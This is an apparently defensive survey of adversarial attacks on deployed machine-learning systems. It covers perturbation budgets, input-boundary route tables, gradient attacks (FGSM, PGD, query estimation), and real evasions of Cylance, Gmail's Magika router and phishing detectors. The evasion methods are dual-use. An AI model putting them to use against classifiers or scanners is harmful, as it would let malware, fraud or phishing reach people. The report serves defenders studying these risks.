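# Securing the inputs of machine-learning models against adversarial attack

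## Input boundaries, adversarial examples and three kinds of failure

A machine-learning model is a function whose internal numbers, called parameters, come from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Once deployed, it returns an output for almost any input. A spam filter scores every message, a face matcher compares every photograph, and a chatbot replies to every prompt. Some inputs come from people who want the output to be wrong or delayed.

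Adversarial machine learning, the study of such attacks, predates the current generation of models. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace attacks on the simple classifiers in spam filters back to 2004. They report that in 2013 two groups independently discovered an effective optimisation method for deceiving neural networks. An operator can respond by trying to repair the model and by controlling what reaches it, which has to start with knowing where inputs enter.

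### From received data to an array of numbers

A model works on numbers, so other software has to convert the file, message or light on a sensor that arrives as input. For example, a photograph that a user uploads arrives as a JPEG file, which is a compressed string of bytes. A decoder expands the bytes into a grid of pixels, each with three colour values between 0 and 255. The software then resizes the grid to the dimensions the model accepts and divides every value by 255, so that all lie between 0 and 1. Often it also subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed standard deviation.

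Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) used such a chain in *The Role of Input Dimensionality*. One of their models uses an image encoder named CLIP, which accepts only pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, so every picture becomes an array of 150,528 numbers whatever its original size. For text, a tokeniser cuts the message into short pieces and replaces each piece with an integer from a fixed list. Decoding, resizing, scaling and tokenising are all called preprocessing.

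*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) divides the path of data through a machine-learning system into four stages. The system collects data from sensors or data stores, processes them digitally, runs the model on them, and passes the output to a person or machine that acts on it. An attacker may interfere at any stage. The input boundary is only part of this attack surface, and consists of all the points where data pass from a source the operator does not control into the processing that feeds the model.

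The input boundary for an uploaded photograph is the upload form, and for a roadside camera it is the lens. The operator may own the camera, the cable and the computer but have no control over what somebody holds up in front of the lens. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, presents a general architecture in which inputs come from human users, sensors and external systems, and the model may also consult outside sources of knowledge. A chatbot that fetches web pages therefore has a boundary at every page it fetches, as well as at the box where the user types.

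The attacker controls the file or scene that crosses the input boundary. Preprocessing then converts it into the array the model receives, so an attacker who wants a particular array must find a file or object that preprocessing will turn into that array.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Let *f* be a classifier that assigns one of several labels to an array *x*, and let *y* be the correct label for *x*. In the usual formal definition, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states in this form, an adversarial example is a point

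*x′* = *x* + *δ*, with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* and *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*.

Here *δ* is the perturbation, a list of changes with one entry for each number in the array. The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of the whole list. The limit *ε* is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make.

A perturbation budget is hard to interpret unless the norm is stated. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single number, while the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes each of 10,000 numbers by 0.01, the perturbation has size 0.01 in the maximum norm and size 1 in the Euclidean norm. If the attacker instead changes only one number, by 1, the Euclidean size is still 1, but the size in the maximum norm is also 1, a hundred times larger.

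Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues set out three conventions that researchers use for what counts as an adversarial example. The model's prediction must change, be wrong for the altered input, or, as in the formula, differ from the correct label of the original. For an accurate model and tiny changes, these conventions nearly always agree, since a tiny change does not alter what a picture shows. With larger changes they can disagree. If somebody repaints a cat until the picture really shows a dog, and the model answers "dog", the result satisfies the formula even though the model is right. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, built an error measure that counts only perturbations that preserve the true label, and found different patterns of vulnerability from those the standard measure shows.

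The formula has a larger limitation, which is that nothing obliges a real attacker to keep *δ* small. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that the literature on defences had mostly studied toy games with no particular security problem behind them. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

- a change that no human could detect;
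- any change that preserves the content of a given original;
- any input that would not look suspicious;
- any input that carries a required payload, such as malware that must still run;
- anything at all.

Their best example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and must get past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture, add a border or point a camera at a television. Viewers will notice the changes but will not mind, because they want the pirate to succeed and only need to be able to follow the fight.

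The limited evidence from actual attackers points the same way. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by computing anything. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) relays a similar judgement about network intrusion detection, that there is no concrete evidence of any real intruder using a model's gradients to evade detection and that simple blind changes are the practical threat. However, the phishing sample contains only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would have excluded any optimised attack that worked well enough to produce a confident wrong answer.

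An adversarial example is any input that someone has deliberately made or altered so that a model handles it wrongly. The version with a small *δ* is a special case that is useful because researchers can measure it. A model that fails within a small budget also fails within every larger budget under the same norm, so the measurement can expose weakness. It offers much less reassurance about security, because a model that withstands changes within *ε* = 0.01 may still fail when someone crops the image.

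How an attacker finds a suitable *δ* depends on their access to the model. White-box access means knowing the model's parameters, which lets the attacker compute the gradient, the rate at which the model's score changes with each number in the input. NIST uses "white-box" more broadly, to mean full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Query access means being able to send inputs to the model and see the scores or labels it returns, without seeing the parameters.

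### Why small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the classic explanation, which requires only multiplication, of why a change too small to notice can affect even a competent classifier.

Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 input numbers by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and chooses between two labels based on whether the score is above or below zero. Some of the weights are 0.01 and the rest are −0.01. The attacker may change each input by at most *ε* = 0.01, which for an image on the 0-to-1 scale is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps.

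An attacker who knows the sign of each weight raises every input whose weight is positive and lowers every input whose weight is negative. Each change then adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score. That is a negligible amount, but there are 10,000 of them and they all push the same way:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0.

Now let the signs be random. Each change still moves the score by 0.0001, but up or down with equal chance, so most of the movement cancels. The expected total is zero. The typical size of the total is its standard deviation, which grows with the square root of the number of terms:

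√10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01.

The two perturbations have the same size in both norms and would look equally faint to a person. One moves the score a hundred times further than the other typically does. Whether 1.0 is a lot depends on how much scores vary anyway. If the inputs varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, ordinary scores would have a standard deviation of 0.25 too, and the aligned change would be four times that. (Neighbouring pixels in real images are far from independent, so the comparison is only a rough one.)

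Partial knowledge of the signs also helps an attacker. Guessing 55 per cent of them correctly is only slightly better than chance, but it moves the score by 0.1 on average, because the right guesses outnumber the wrong ones by a tenth of the total. That is ten times the typical effect of random noise.

Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that, for a model with *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, the aligned change moves the score by *εmn*. This shift grows with the number of inputs, while the maximum norm of the perturbation stays at *ε*. They tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6 per cent of ordinary images and 99 per cent of images altered with a budget of 0.25 per pixel, which is large enough to see but left the digits readable. For a deep network, they used the signs of the gradient instead of the signs of the weights.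 A change about as large as the smallest step in an 8-bit image was enough to alter the label that a well-known image classifier gave to a photograph.

### What the linear account leaves unexplained

In 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* called this linear explanation "currently generally accepted". It accounts for why very simple models are vulnerable, why random noise is mostly harmless, and why one quick calculation is often enough for an attack. But deep networks are not linear, and the explanation holds only if they are nearly linear over the short distance between an image and its altered copy.

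Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear explanation of adversarial examples in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many networks consist of linear pieces, and the paper gives a way to compute every point where a straight line between two inputs passes from one piece to another. If the linear explanation held literally, an image and its adversarial copy would lie on the same piece. Instead, the line between them crossed many pieces, and more than a line of the same length in a random direction did. The slopes on these pieces also differed from the slope at the original image by more than 250 per cent on average, so the explanation did not hold even approximately.

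This result shows that the network is not flat between the two images. Aligned changes can still add up, because a gradient can have mostly the right signs even where its size is badly off. But the linear model is a poor guide to how far a deep network's score will move. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) adds a related objection to the linear model. Attacks that recompute the gradient after each of many small steps beat attacks that take one large step, and recomputing would not help if the function were truly linear.

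Goodfellow and colleagues expected more non-linear models to resist attack better, but Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attack were more linear than ordinary ones, with up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same change in input. They left open whether this linearity causes the resistance.

The role of the number of inputs is the part of the account that has held up best. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on three collections of images, each at four resolutions, and measured the smallest change that would deceive each network on 90 per cent of the images. Attacks became easier as resolution rose. For the undefended CLIP-based model on pictures of vegetable seeds, the necessary mean squared change fell about tenfold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. At the higher resolution, it corresponds to a typical change of 0.0004 per value, roughly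 a tenth of one brightness step. An ordinary 8-bit image cannot store most changes of that size, so the figure applies to an attacker who can write numbers straight into the array, which a real input boundary may not allow.

Researchers still disagree about why more inputs help the attacker. Several theorems derive the effect from geometry alone, but they assume that the images of each class are spread fairly evenly through the space of possible arrays. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the spread and found that each class occupies a tiny fraction of the space, and that this fraction is smaller at higher resolutions. The theorems therefore do not settle the question for real images.

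*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists other candidate explanations, including a reliance on features that predict well in ordinary data but break under slight changes. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) propose that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so that changing one concept disturbs others. They showed that this overlap is enough to create vulnerability in small synthetic cases. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) favours the same explanation but acknowledges that none is widely accepted. Operators therefore have no known single cause to remove, and it is prudent to assume that a deployed model has such errors and that somebody could find them.

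### Integrity, availability and reliability

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on predictive systems by what the attacker wants. In an integrity violation, the attacker forces the system "to misperform against its intended objectives" and give outputs that suit the attacker. In an availability breakdown, the attacker disrupts other people's ability "to obtain timely and reliable access" to the service. The third goal in NIST's classification is privacy compromise, in which the system leaks training data or details of the model.

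Kiribuchi and colleagues connect these goals to particular attacks on inputs. Evasion, the use of adversarial examples against a deployed model, damages integrity. An energy-latency attack, whose inputs make the model do far more work than usual, damages availability. NIST lists prompt injection under both integrity and availability. In this attack, a language model follows text in its input as an instruction, against the intent of its operator or user.

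Reliability is not on NIST's list of goals and has no entry in its glossary. It makes sense to treat it separately from integrity and availability, which can fail in a single transaction. A service is reliable if it keeps performing correctly over a stated period and range of conditions. A claim of reliability can't be tested unless it specifies both.

An imaginary service screens photographs for a social network. It promises the right decision within two seconds on nearly all uploads, over a month, from any common phone. One attacker discovers that adding a certain border makes forbidden pictures pass, and shares the trick. Every decision still arrives within two seconds, but thousands are wrong, and the service misses its target through a loss of integrity. Another attacker uploads files that each take a minute to process. Every decision is correct, but honest users wait behind those files,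 and the service misses the same target through a loss of availability. The first attack damaged reliability because it was repeated. A single forbidden picture getting through would still have been a failure of integrity, but it would hardly have changed the monthly figure.

One failure can also cause the other. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) points out that availability makes sense only for a whole system but may depend on the integrity of the model inside it. If the photograph service responds to the border trick by sending every bordered picture to human reviewers, the model's wrong answers will have led to delays.

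### What a weak boundary can and cannot do

All of these attacks act on a model that has finished training. In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants new errors by tampering with the training data, or with the model itself during training. Poisoning has its own defences and is outside the scope of this report. In some companies, though, the two kinds of attack are harder to separate. The architecture that Kiribuchi and colleagues draw includes periodic retraining on data from live operation, so an input that a model misjudges today may be used to train its successor.

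The thesis to test is that a weak input boundary exposes errors the model already has, and determines who can exploit them, how precisely and how often. In the linear example, the weights and the perturbation that moves the score by 1.0 existed before any attacker arrived. The operator can still control whether strangers may submit inputs, whether those inputs can carry changes as small as 0.01, and how many attempts a stranger gets to learn the signs of the weights.

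The thesis could be wrong, or less useful than it sounds. The boxing pirate needs neither precision nor knowledge of the model, and if most attackers resemble the pirate, limits on precision will stop few of them. Preprocessing is a harder case. If resizing can turn a harmless-looking file into an array that shows something else, the model may classify the array correctly, but the system will still be wrong about the file because of an error at the input boundary rather than in the model.

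## Tracing how data reach the model, and how deployed systems have been deceived

To learn what a weak input boundary exposes, an operator first has to find the boundary by listing every route by which outside data reach the model. The easiest way is to work backwards from the array or text the model receives, finding the code that produced each part and tracing that code's inputs upstream until they come from someone the operator does not control.

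### A table of routes

Most routes to the model fall into six kinds: files that users upload, programming interfaces (APIs) through which another company's software sends data directly, sensors, stored features, retrieved documents, and the outputs of other models. A stored feature is a fact, such as the age of a customer's account, that the system keeps in a database and feeds to the model alongside new data. For each route, the operator records who can write to it and how often, how precisely they can control the values that arrive, and what they see in return.

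A hypothetical car insurer uses three models to process claims. Customers send photographs of the damage through an app, and partner garages send them through an API. An image model labels the damage as cosmetic, repairable or beyond repair. A language model summarises any attached letters and looks up the prices of parts on suppliers' websites. A payment model takes the label, the summary and the customer's claims history, and either approves payment at once or refers the claim to a human assessor.

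| Route | Who can write to it | How exactly they control the values | How often they can try | What they see in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph uploaded from the app | Any customer, or anyone using a customer's account | Exactly: the server accepts any JPEG file | 20 times a day | The damage label, within seconds |
| Garages' API | Staff of 400 garages, or anyone with a garage's password | Exactly, pixel by pixel | Thousands of times a day | The label and a confidence score |
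| Camera in the customer's phone | Anyone who can touch the car or hold something in front of it | Roughly: light, angle and blur interfere | As for the app | As for the app |
| Attached letters | Customers, garages, lawyers, doctors | Exactly, including text too faint for a person to notice | Once or twice per claim | A reply, days later |
| Stored claims history | Customers, through earlier forms; the insurer's staff | A few fields, mostly with fixed choices | Rarely | Nothing directly |
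| Retrieved prices of parts | Suppliers, or anyone who breaks into their websites | Exactly | Whenever they like | Nothing directly |
| Outputs of the image and language models | Nobody outside directly; indirectly, anyone in the rows above | One of three labels, or the wording of a summary | As for the rows above | A payment, or a call from an assessor |

For the image model, the garages' API is the most exposed route. A dishonest garage employee can set every pixel, try thousands of variants a day and see a score for each. The app is meant for customers to photograph the dent with a phone, but it sends the photograph to a server. Unless the server can tell where a file came from, a customer can skip the camera and send any file.

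An attacker can also combine rows. The same image model serves the app and the API, so somebody could use a garage's account to find a picture that the model misjudges, then submit it through the app as a customer to get a payout. Anyone who can influence the image model also has some control over what the payment model receives, though the insurer's engineers may think of labels and summaries as internal data.

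If the operator has published the model or sells it inside a product, an attacker can make unlimited attempts on a copy without appearing in the operator's logs.

Attackers can also learn from outputs less obvious than a reply on a screen. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes a Proofpoint spam filter that placed metadata in the emails it processed. Outsiders built an imitation of the model from the metadata, then used the imitation to prepare messages that evaded the real one. Facebook's spam detection reveals much less. According to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), it combines several layers of checks and does not respond immediately, so a spammer cannot easily tell which layer flagged what.

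### Why there is often no gate

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published principles for designing secure computer systems. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, a talk by Nicolas Papernot, applies ten of them to machine learning. Two of the ten apply directly to inputs. Under "fail-safe defaults", a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Under "complete mediation", it checks every access to every object.

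An ordinary classifier has the opposite default, because it returns an answer for any input. Papernot's example is a medical insurer whose model has three labels: high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. If somebody submits the record of a patient who is merely nearsighted, the model must still choose one of the three. Nothing checks that the record is the kind the model was built for, yet the insurer expects a correct answer. The mistake would remain even if the model had learned its training data perfectly. Papernot traces the problem to an assumption behind almost all learning algorithms, that the data a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data, which would make a gate unnecessary.

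His remark that no process verifies inputs is a generalisation about how people build models, made without surveying companies. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to field evidence. The team, mostly from Microsoft Research, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They found that the methods for keeping invalid inputs away from the models were "less robust and more ad-hoc than the models themselves".

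Part of the difficulty is that nobody has defined a valid input. Our imaginary insurer might want to reject a photograph of a photograph, since a fraudster could print a picture of somebody else's wreck. But an honest customer might also photograph a print supplied by the garage. Even where a definition exists, the data needed to train a check may be missing. Evtimov and colleagues note that the large collections used for object detection do not distinguish printed or projected objects from real ones. For speech, the standard collection for detecting spoofed recordings held 18,000 utterances, compared with more than 65,000 for a transcription task. Evtimov and colleagues also expected a learned check to be vulnerable to adversarial examples itself, but left others to test whether a single input could deceive both the check and the model.

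Their most useful finding is that the vulnerabilities they discovered in chains of models often lay in the ordinary code that combined the models' outputs, and making each model more accurate did not fix them. If one model fails to stop an invalid input, the models downstream receive data outside the range they were designed for. An adversarial input may then give the attacker control of the whole system, and even an input that is only strange can cause behaviour that reveals how the system works.

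Suppose a customer sends the insurer a photograph of a dog. The image model has no label for "not a car", so it returns "cosmetic damage". Because that is a valid value, a check on the payment model's inputs does not catch the error, and the insurer pays a small sum. To prevent this, the insurer has to check the photograph before it reaches the image model, or the image model has to pass on some indication of uncertainty with its label.

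Evtimov and colleagues do not name the product or count its failures, so we can't tell from their account how common such chains are. Encouragingly, their own attacks seldom worked the first time, even with complete knowledge of the software and the models' parameters, which is a reason to take the "how often" column seriously. They also found it quicker to add defences around an unchanged model than to replace the model. Other code often depended on the old model's outputs, and some systems had to run old and new versions in parallel. Each old version still in service needs its own entry in the table of routes.

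### Files that malware scanners let through

Attackers can exploit an exception to a model's decisions if anyone can trigger it, as the 2019 bypass of Cylance, an anti-virus product, showed. According to Raff and colleagues, Cylance combined a learned detector with a whitelist of features that identified harmless programs, which prevented false alarms. Researchers reverse-engineered the product, recovered the whitelist and inserted strings from it into malicious files, which the product then classified as harmless.

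The attack could come through any file that arrived on a protected computer. Anybody could copy the features that earned a program the exemption, and the product had no way to establish that the program really was one of the trusted ones. The company also sold the product to home users, who could take it apart at leisure. Raff and colleagues class the case as a disclosure, meaning that outsiders reported the flaw and the company responded. They see an obvious criminal use for the flaw but no confirmed instance of it. In 2005 two researchers had already described the same trick against spam filters, a "good word" attack that adds words typical of honest mail to a message.

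A more recent demonstration exploited a chain of models at Google. Running Gmail's most advanced malware scanners on every attachment would take too many resources, so a quick check looks for known malware first, and then a router identifies the file type and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in it. Part of this routing relies on Magika, a small neural network that Google has also published. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) reasoned that an attacker could trick Magika into sending a malicious PDF to the wrong scanner, such as the one for Windows programs, without having to deceive the PDF scanner.

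Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The version in Gmail had the same parameters as the published one, so the researchers had white-box access. They used the gradient to find the bytes that most influenced the answer, tried other values there, kept whichever change most increased the model's error, and repeated. When they could change any byte, even if the file no longer opened, changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify 90 per cent of files.

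A criminal needs the file to work, however, so the researchers restricted the attack to "blind spots", such as comments, which can change without affecting what the file does. In seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents, changing 13 bytes was enough in 90 per cent of cases, and every attempt succeeded with more changes.

Those percentages apply to Magika alone. The test of Gmail itself was a single proof of concept, in which a malicious PDF got through from one of the researchers' accounts to another. Gmail also ran simpler checks on file names. It refused any attachment whose name ended in ".exe", and it appeared to send any file whose name ended in ".pdf" straight to the PDF scanner, whatever Magika concluded. The researchers therefore had to remove the ending, which makes it less certain that a victim's computer will open the file, although Ubuntu, a version of Linux,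 still did. They had also picked a PDF that popular anti-virus programs did not recognise.

The system lacked a second check of the file type for attachments whose names did not indicate it, or a scanner that responded when it received the wrong kind of file. Removing Magika would have had a drawback, because Google credits it with sending 11 per cent more files to specialist scanners. Google instead deployed a hardened version in Gmail. A well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to fool this version 20 per cent of the time.

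### Web pages that phishing detectors missed

Criminals' phishing pages, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords, provide evidence of how deployed systems are deceived. Many recent detectors take a screenshot of a page and compare its appearance with a list of well-known brands. If the page looks like PayPal but its address does not belong to PayPal, the detector flags it. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) report in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* that some security companies have begun to deploy such detectors.

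NIST's taxonomy cites the failures of a commercial detector owned by a company that shared its data with Apruzzese and colleagues. According to the researchers' slides, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples in July 2022, roughly twice the number in NIST's summary. The vast majority of these samples were unlike anything in its training data. The 100 pages that attackers had altered came from a small subset of the rest, and the attackers used techniques that had "been known for decades".

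The data reached the detector through web pages, which their owners control completely and can change at any time. The consequence is harder to establish because two papers describe the samples differently. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the 9,000 samples as uncertain cases that went to human experts, in which case the direct damage was the experts' lost time. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, call the same samples false negatives and say that the 100 pages bypassed the detector, which would mean the criminals got through. On either account, the detector could not reliably recognise familiar brands that had been slightly altered.

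Yuan, Hao and colleagues also tested whether such pages still deceive people. They showed screenshots to 470 participants, half of whom saw ordinary phishing pages and half of whom saw pages that had evaded a detector. Participants spotted the criminals' evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing, and they readily noticed pages to which the researchers had added typing errors. But three other alterations that defeated the researchers' own detector, including a new background image, left the page about as convincing as before. The participants knew the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than they would have been at home.

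Attackers can also remove the features a detector relies on. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness* (2024), which includes a manual analysis of 6,000 detection failures, notes that removing the logo defeats any method that identifies the brand by its logo.

An attacker may only need to remove a logo for a few seconds. *I can't recognize (yet)*, by Yuan, Rado and colleagues, tested published phishing detectors on pages whose logos appeared gradually, either from top to bottom or from blurred to sharp. One of them, PhishIntention, takes its screenshot after two seconds, but an average page takes 7.2 seconds to load. When only a quarter of the logo was visible in the screenshot, the detection rates of PhishIntention and a similar system, Phishpedia, fell from 100 per cent to zero. A newer detector that uses a language model still caught 30 per cent of the pages. A fourth, which examines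 the whole page, seemed to resist the attack, but the researchers traced this to a quirk that an attacker could easily avoid. In a separate study of 247 people, participants trusted 70 per cent of the altered pages.

The missing control was a check that the page had finished loading before the detector judged it. Of 24 earlier papers on visual phishing detection that Yuan, Rado and colleagues examined, only three stated when the detector took its screenshot. The default made matters worse. These detectors treat any page that matches no known brand as harmless, so an attacker only has to prevent a match. This is the reverse of a fail-safe default, but the designers chose it because most web pages match no brand on the list, and a detector that blocked them all would be useless.

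There is no sign that criminals have copied this method, although researchers who worked with a company on an earlier study confirmed that it has similar problems with slow pages. Criminals do get phishing past deployed defences by other means. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues collected messages that employees of five companies reported over ten months, all of which had passed every security layer in place. It is unclear how many of those layers used machine learning, so the study is better evidence of the attackers' persistence than of any weakness in a model.

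### What real attackers need

These cases bear on Gilmer and colleagues' objection that few real attackers need a change nobody can see. Evtimov and colleagues agreed after their own study. In their experience, much cruder attacks were more likely and just as hard to stop. However, people in this dispute tend to confuse the claim that attackers do not need small changes with the claim that they do not need to compute anything.

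The cases mostly support the claim about small changes. Nasr and colleagues counted every byte so that they could compare defences, but they agree that the count matters little to a criminal. A malicious file only has to work, and a thousand altered bytes in a hidden comment are no more conspicuous than ten. Phishing is a partial exception, since a page has to deceive a person as well as a detector, and the study by Yuan, Hao and colleagues suggests that clumsy alterations lose victims. Yet people tended to overlook a new background, which is a large change. The phisher needs a page that arouses no suspicion, which is a different requirement from a small *ε*.

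The claim about computing is less settled. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They also examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query. The first- and third-place teams, which used 320 and 608 queries, relied entirely on their own knowledge of phishing. *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter on systems with machine-learning components, similarly contrasts spammers, who work by trial and error, with academics, who carry out essentially all sophisticated attacks on specific models. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* gives a reason for this in network intrusion detection: outsiders neither possess the model nor have any ordinary way to query it.

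Nasr and colleagues accept the usual explanation, that computing an attack is rarely the easiest way to reach a criminal goal, but argue that it was the easiest way in their own case, Gmail. The alternative was to disguise the malware from a specialist scanner, which takes slow, expert work. The router was an ordinary neural network with published parameters, and standard techniques defeated it.

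This is good evidence that computed attacks are sometimes worthwhile. It does not show that criminals use them, because the attackers were researchers, several of them at Google, working with Gmail's permission. The absence of reported incidents is weak evidence that criminals don't, since a file that slips through unnoticed goes unreported. Apruzzese and colleagues answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" when asked whether real attackers compute gradients.

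An operator can use the route table to see where a computed attack would be easy, without waiting for the answer. Such an attack is plausible wherever an outsider can both obtain a copy of the model and set the input values exactly, as with Gmail. On the other routes, the more likely threats are blurred logos, missing logos and pictures of the wrong car.

### When an operator needs a robust model

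A robust model is trained or designed to resist adversarial examples. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies do not need one, because robustness has substantial drawbacks and other controls are often enough. By their estimate, training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, and the resulting model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

They weigh the loss of accuracy with a simple calculation. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy that the robust model gives up. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on anything else. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

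*z* = *pA*.

Suppose the insurer's ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and one photograph in 100 is an attack. Out of 1,000 photographs, 990 are genuine, and the model gets 5 per cent of them wrong, which is 49.5 errors. All ten attacks succeed, bringing the total to 59.5 errors, or 5.95 per cent. A robust model must therefore classify at least 94.05 per cent of all photographs correctly to be worth having, even if training it costs nothing extra.

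But errors rarely cost the same. An honest customer whose claim goes to the wrong queue will telephone, while a fraudster who gets paid will disappear. If a successful attack costs *r* times as much as an ordinary error, the same reasoning gives

*z* = *rpA* / (1 − *p* + *rp*).

With *r* = 10, the robust model breaks even at about 86.3 per cent accuracy. The case for robustness therefore depends heavily on two numbers, *r* and *p*, that few operators have measured. Raff and colleagues recommend carefully checking a random sample of predictions, which would give an upper bound on *p*, at least for attacks that a careful person can recognise.

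They say three kinds of organisation should take robustness seriously from the start: those that offer attackers a high reward, such as banks; those whose models other companies build into their own products; and governments and their suppliers. In their eight case studies, robust models helped most when attackers could get hold of the model, either because customers received a copy, as with Cylance, or because somebody had already stolen data. The only case that was clearly a crime for profit was a $77 million invoice fraud against a Chinese government tax office, in which criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to deceive face recognition. For that case, their recommendation was stronger proof of identity instead of a more robust model.

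By these criteria the imaginary insurer is a borderline case. It pays out money, but only in small sums, and it does not distribute its models. It would do better to start with the garages' API, by no longer returning scores and by limiting the number of attempts. It should not treat this decision as permanent, because *p* depends on what attackers know. If one garage finds a picture that always triggers a payment and shares it, the share of attacks can rise from almost nothing within days. Raff and colleagues expect that, as companies improve their other defences, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option left.

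## What each degree of access is worth to an attacker

How hard it is to find an input that fools a model depends mostly on what the attacker can see of the model. An attacker who has the parameters can calculate how to change an input. One who has only a similar model can calculate a change for that model and hope it also works on the target. An attacker with neither can send queries to the target and learn from the answers, which takes far fewer attempts if the answers include scores than if they are only labels.

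The attacker's goal also affects how hard the attack is. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. For example, a customer who wants the insurer to write off a car in good condition needs a targeted attack that produces the label "beyond repair". Many of the figures below come from experiments on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where producing a chosen label is much harder than producing any wrong one.

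### Calculating the change from the parameters

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, *L*(*x*, *y*), a number that is large when the model gives the correct label *y* a low score. An attacker with the parameters can calculate how the loss changes with each number in the input. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every input number by the whole budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

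*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*)).

∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input. The attack makes the aligned change from the linear example and takes one gradient calculation. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to make a deep network misread 89.4 per cent of handwritten digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.25.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

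*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*))).

*α* is the step size, and Π is a projection that returns the image to the permitted range. Under the maximum norm, Π clips any value that has moved more than *ε* from where it started. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used steps of 2 and a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. A value that moves the same way four times therefore reaches its limit, and later steps can only move it back if the earlier direction was wrong.

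Mądry and colleagues tested the single-step method and PGD on a network they had trained to resist attack, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The network classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. The single-step method reduced this to 56.1 per cent, seven steps of PGD to 50.0 per cent, and 20 steps to 45.8 per cent. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the extra steps help because the gradient changes along the way. Mądry and colleagues found that one step often did about as well as several when the budget was small.

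An ordinary network is much easier to fool. According to *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), PGD succeeded against an undefended ImageNet classifier on 99.9 per cent of images, using an average of 20 queries each. The attacker can run all of these queries on a private copy of the model, so the operator sees only the final image.

### What a gradient costs without the parameters

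An attacker who can see scores can estimate the gradient by experiment. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the usual two-sided formula. If *F* is the score, *h* a small number, and *e*ᵢ an array with 1 in position *i* and 0 everywhere else, then

∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ ≈ [*F*(*x* + *he*ᵢ) − *F*(*x* − *he*ᵢ)] / 2*h*.

An attacker can estimate the gradient from the model's scores by raising one input value slightly, lowering it slightly, and comparing the two scores. This takes two queries per value. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so the whole gradient takes 301,056 queries. PGD needs a new gradient at every step, so 20 steps would take about six million queries.

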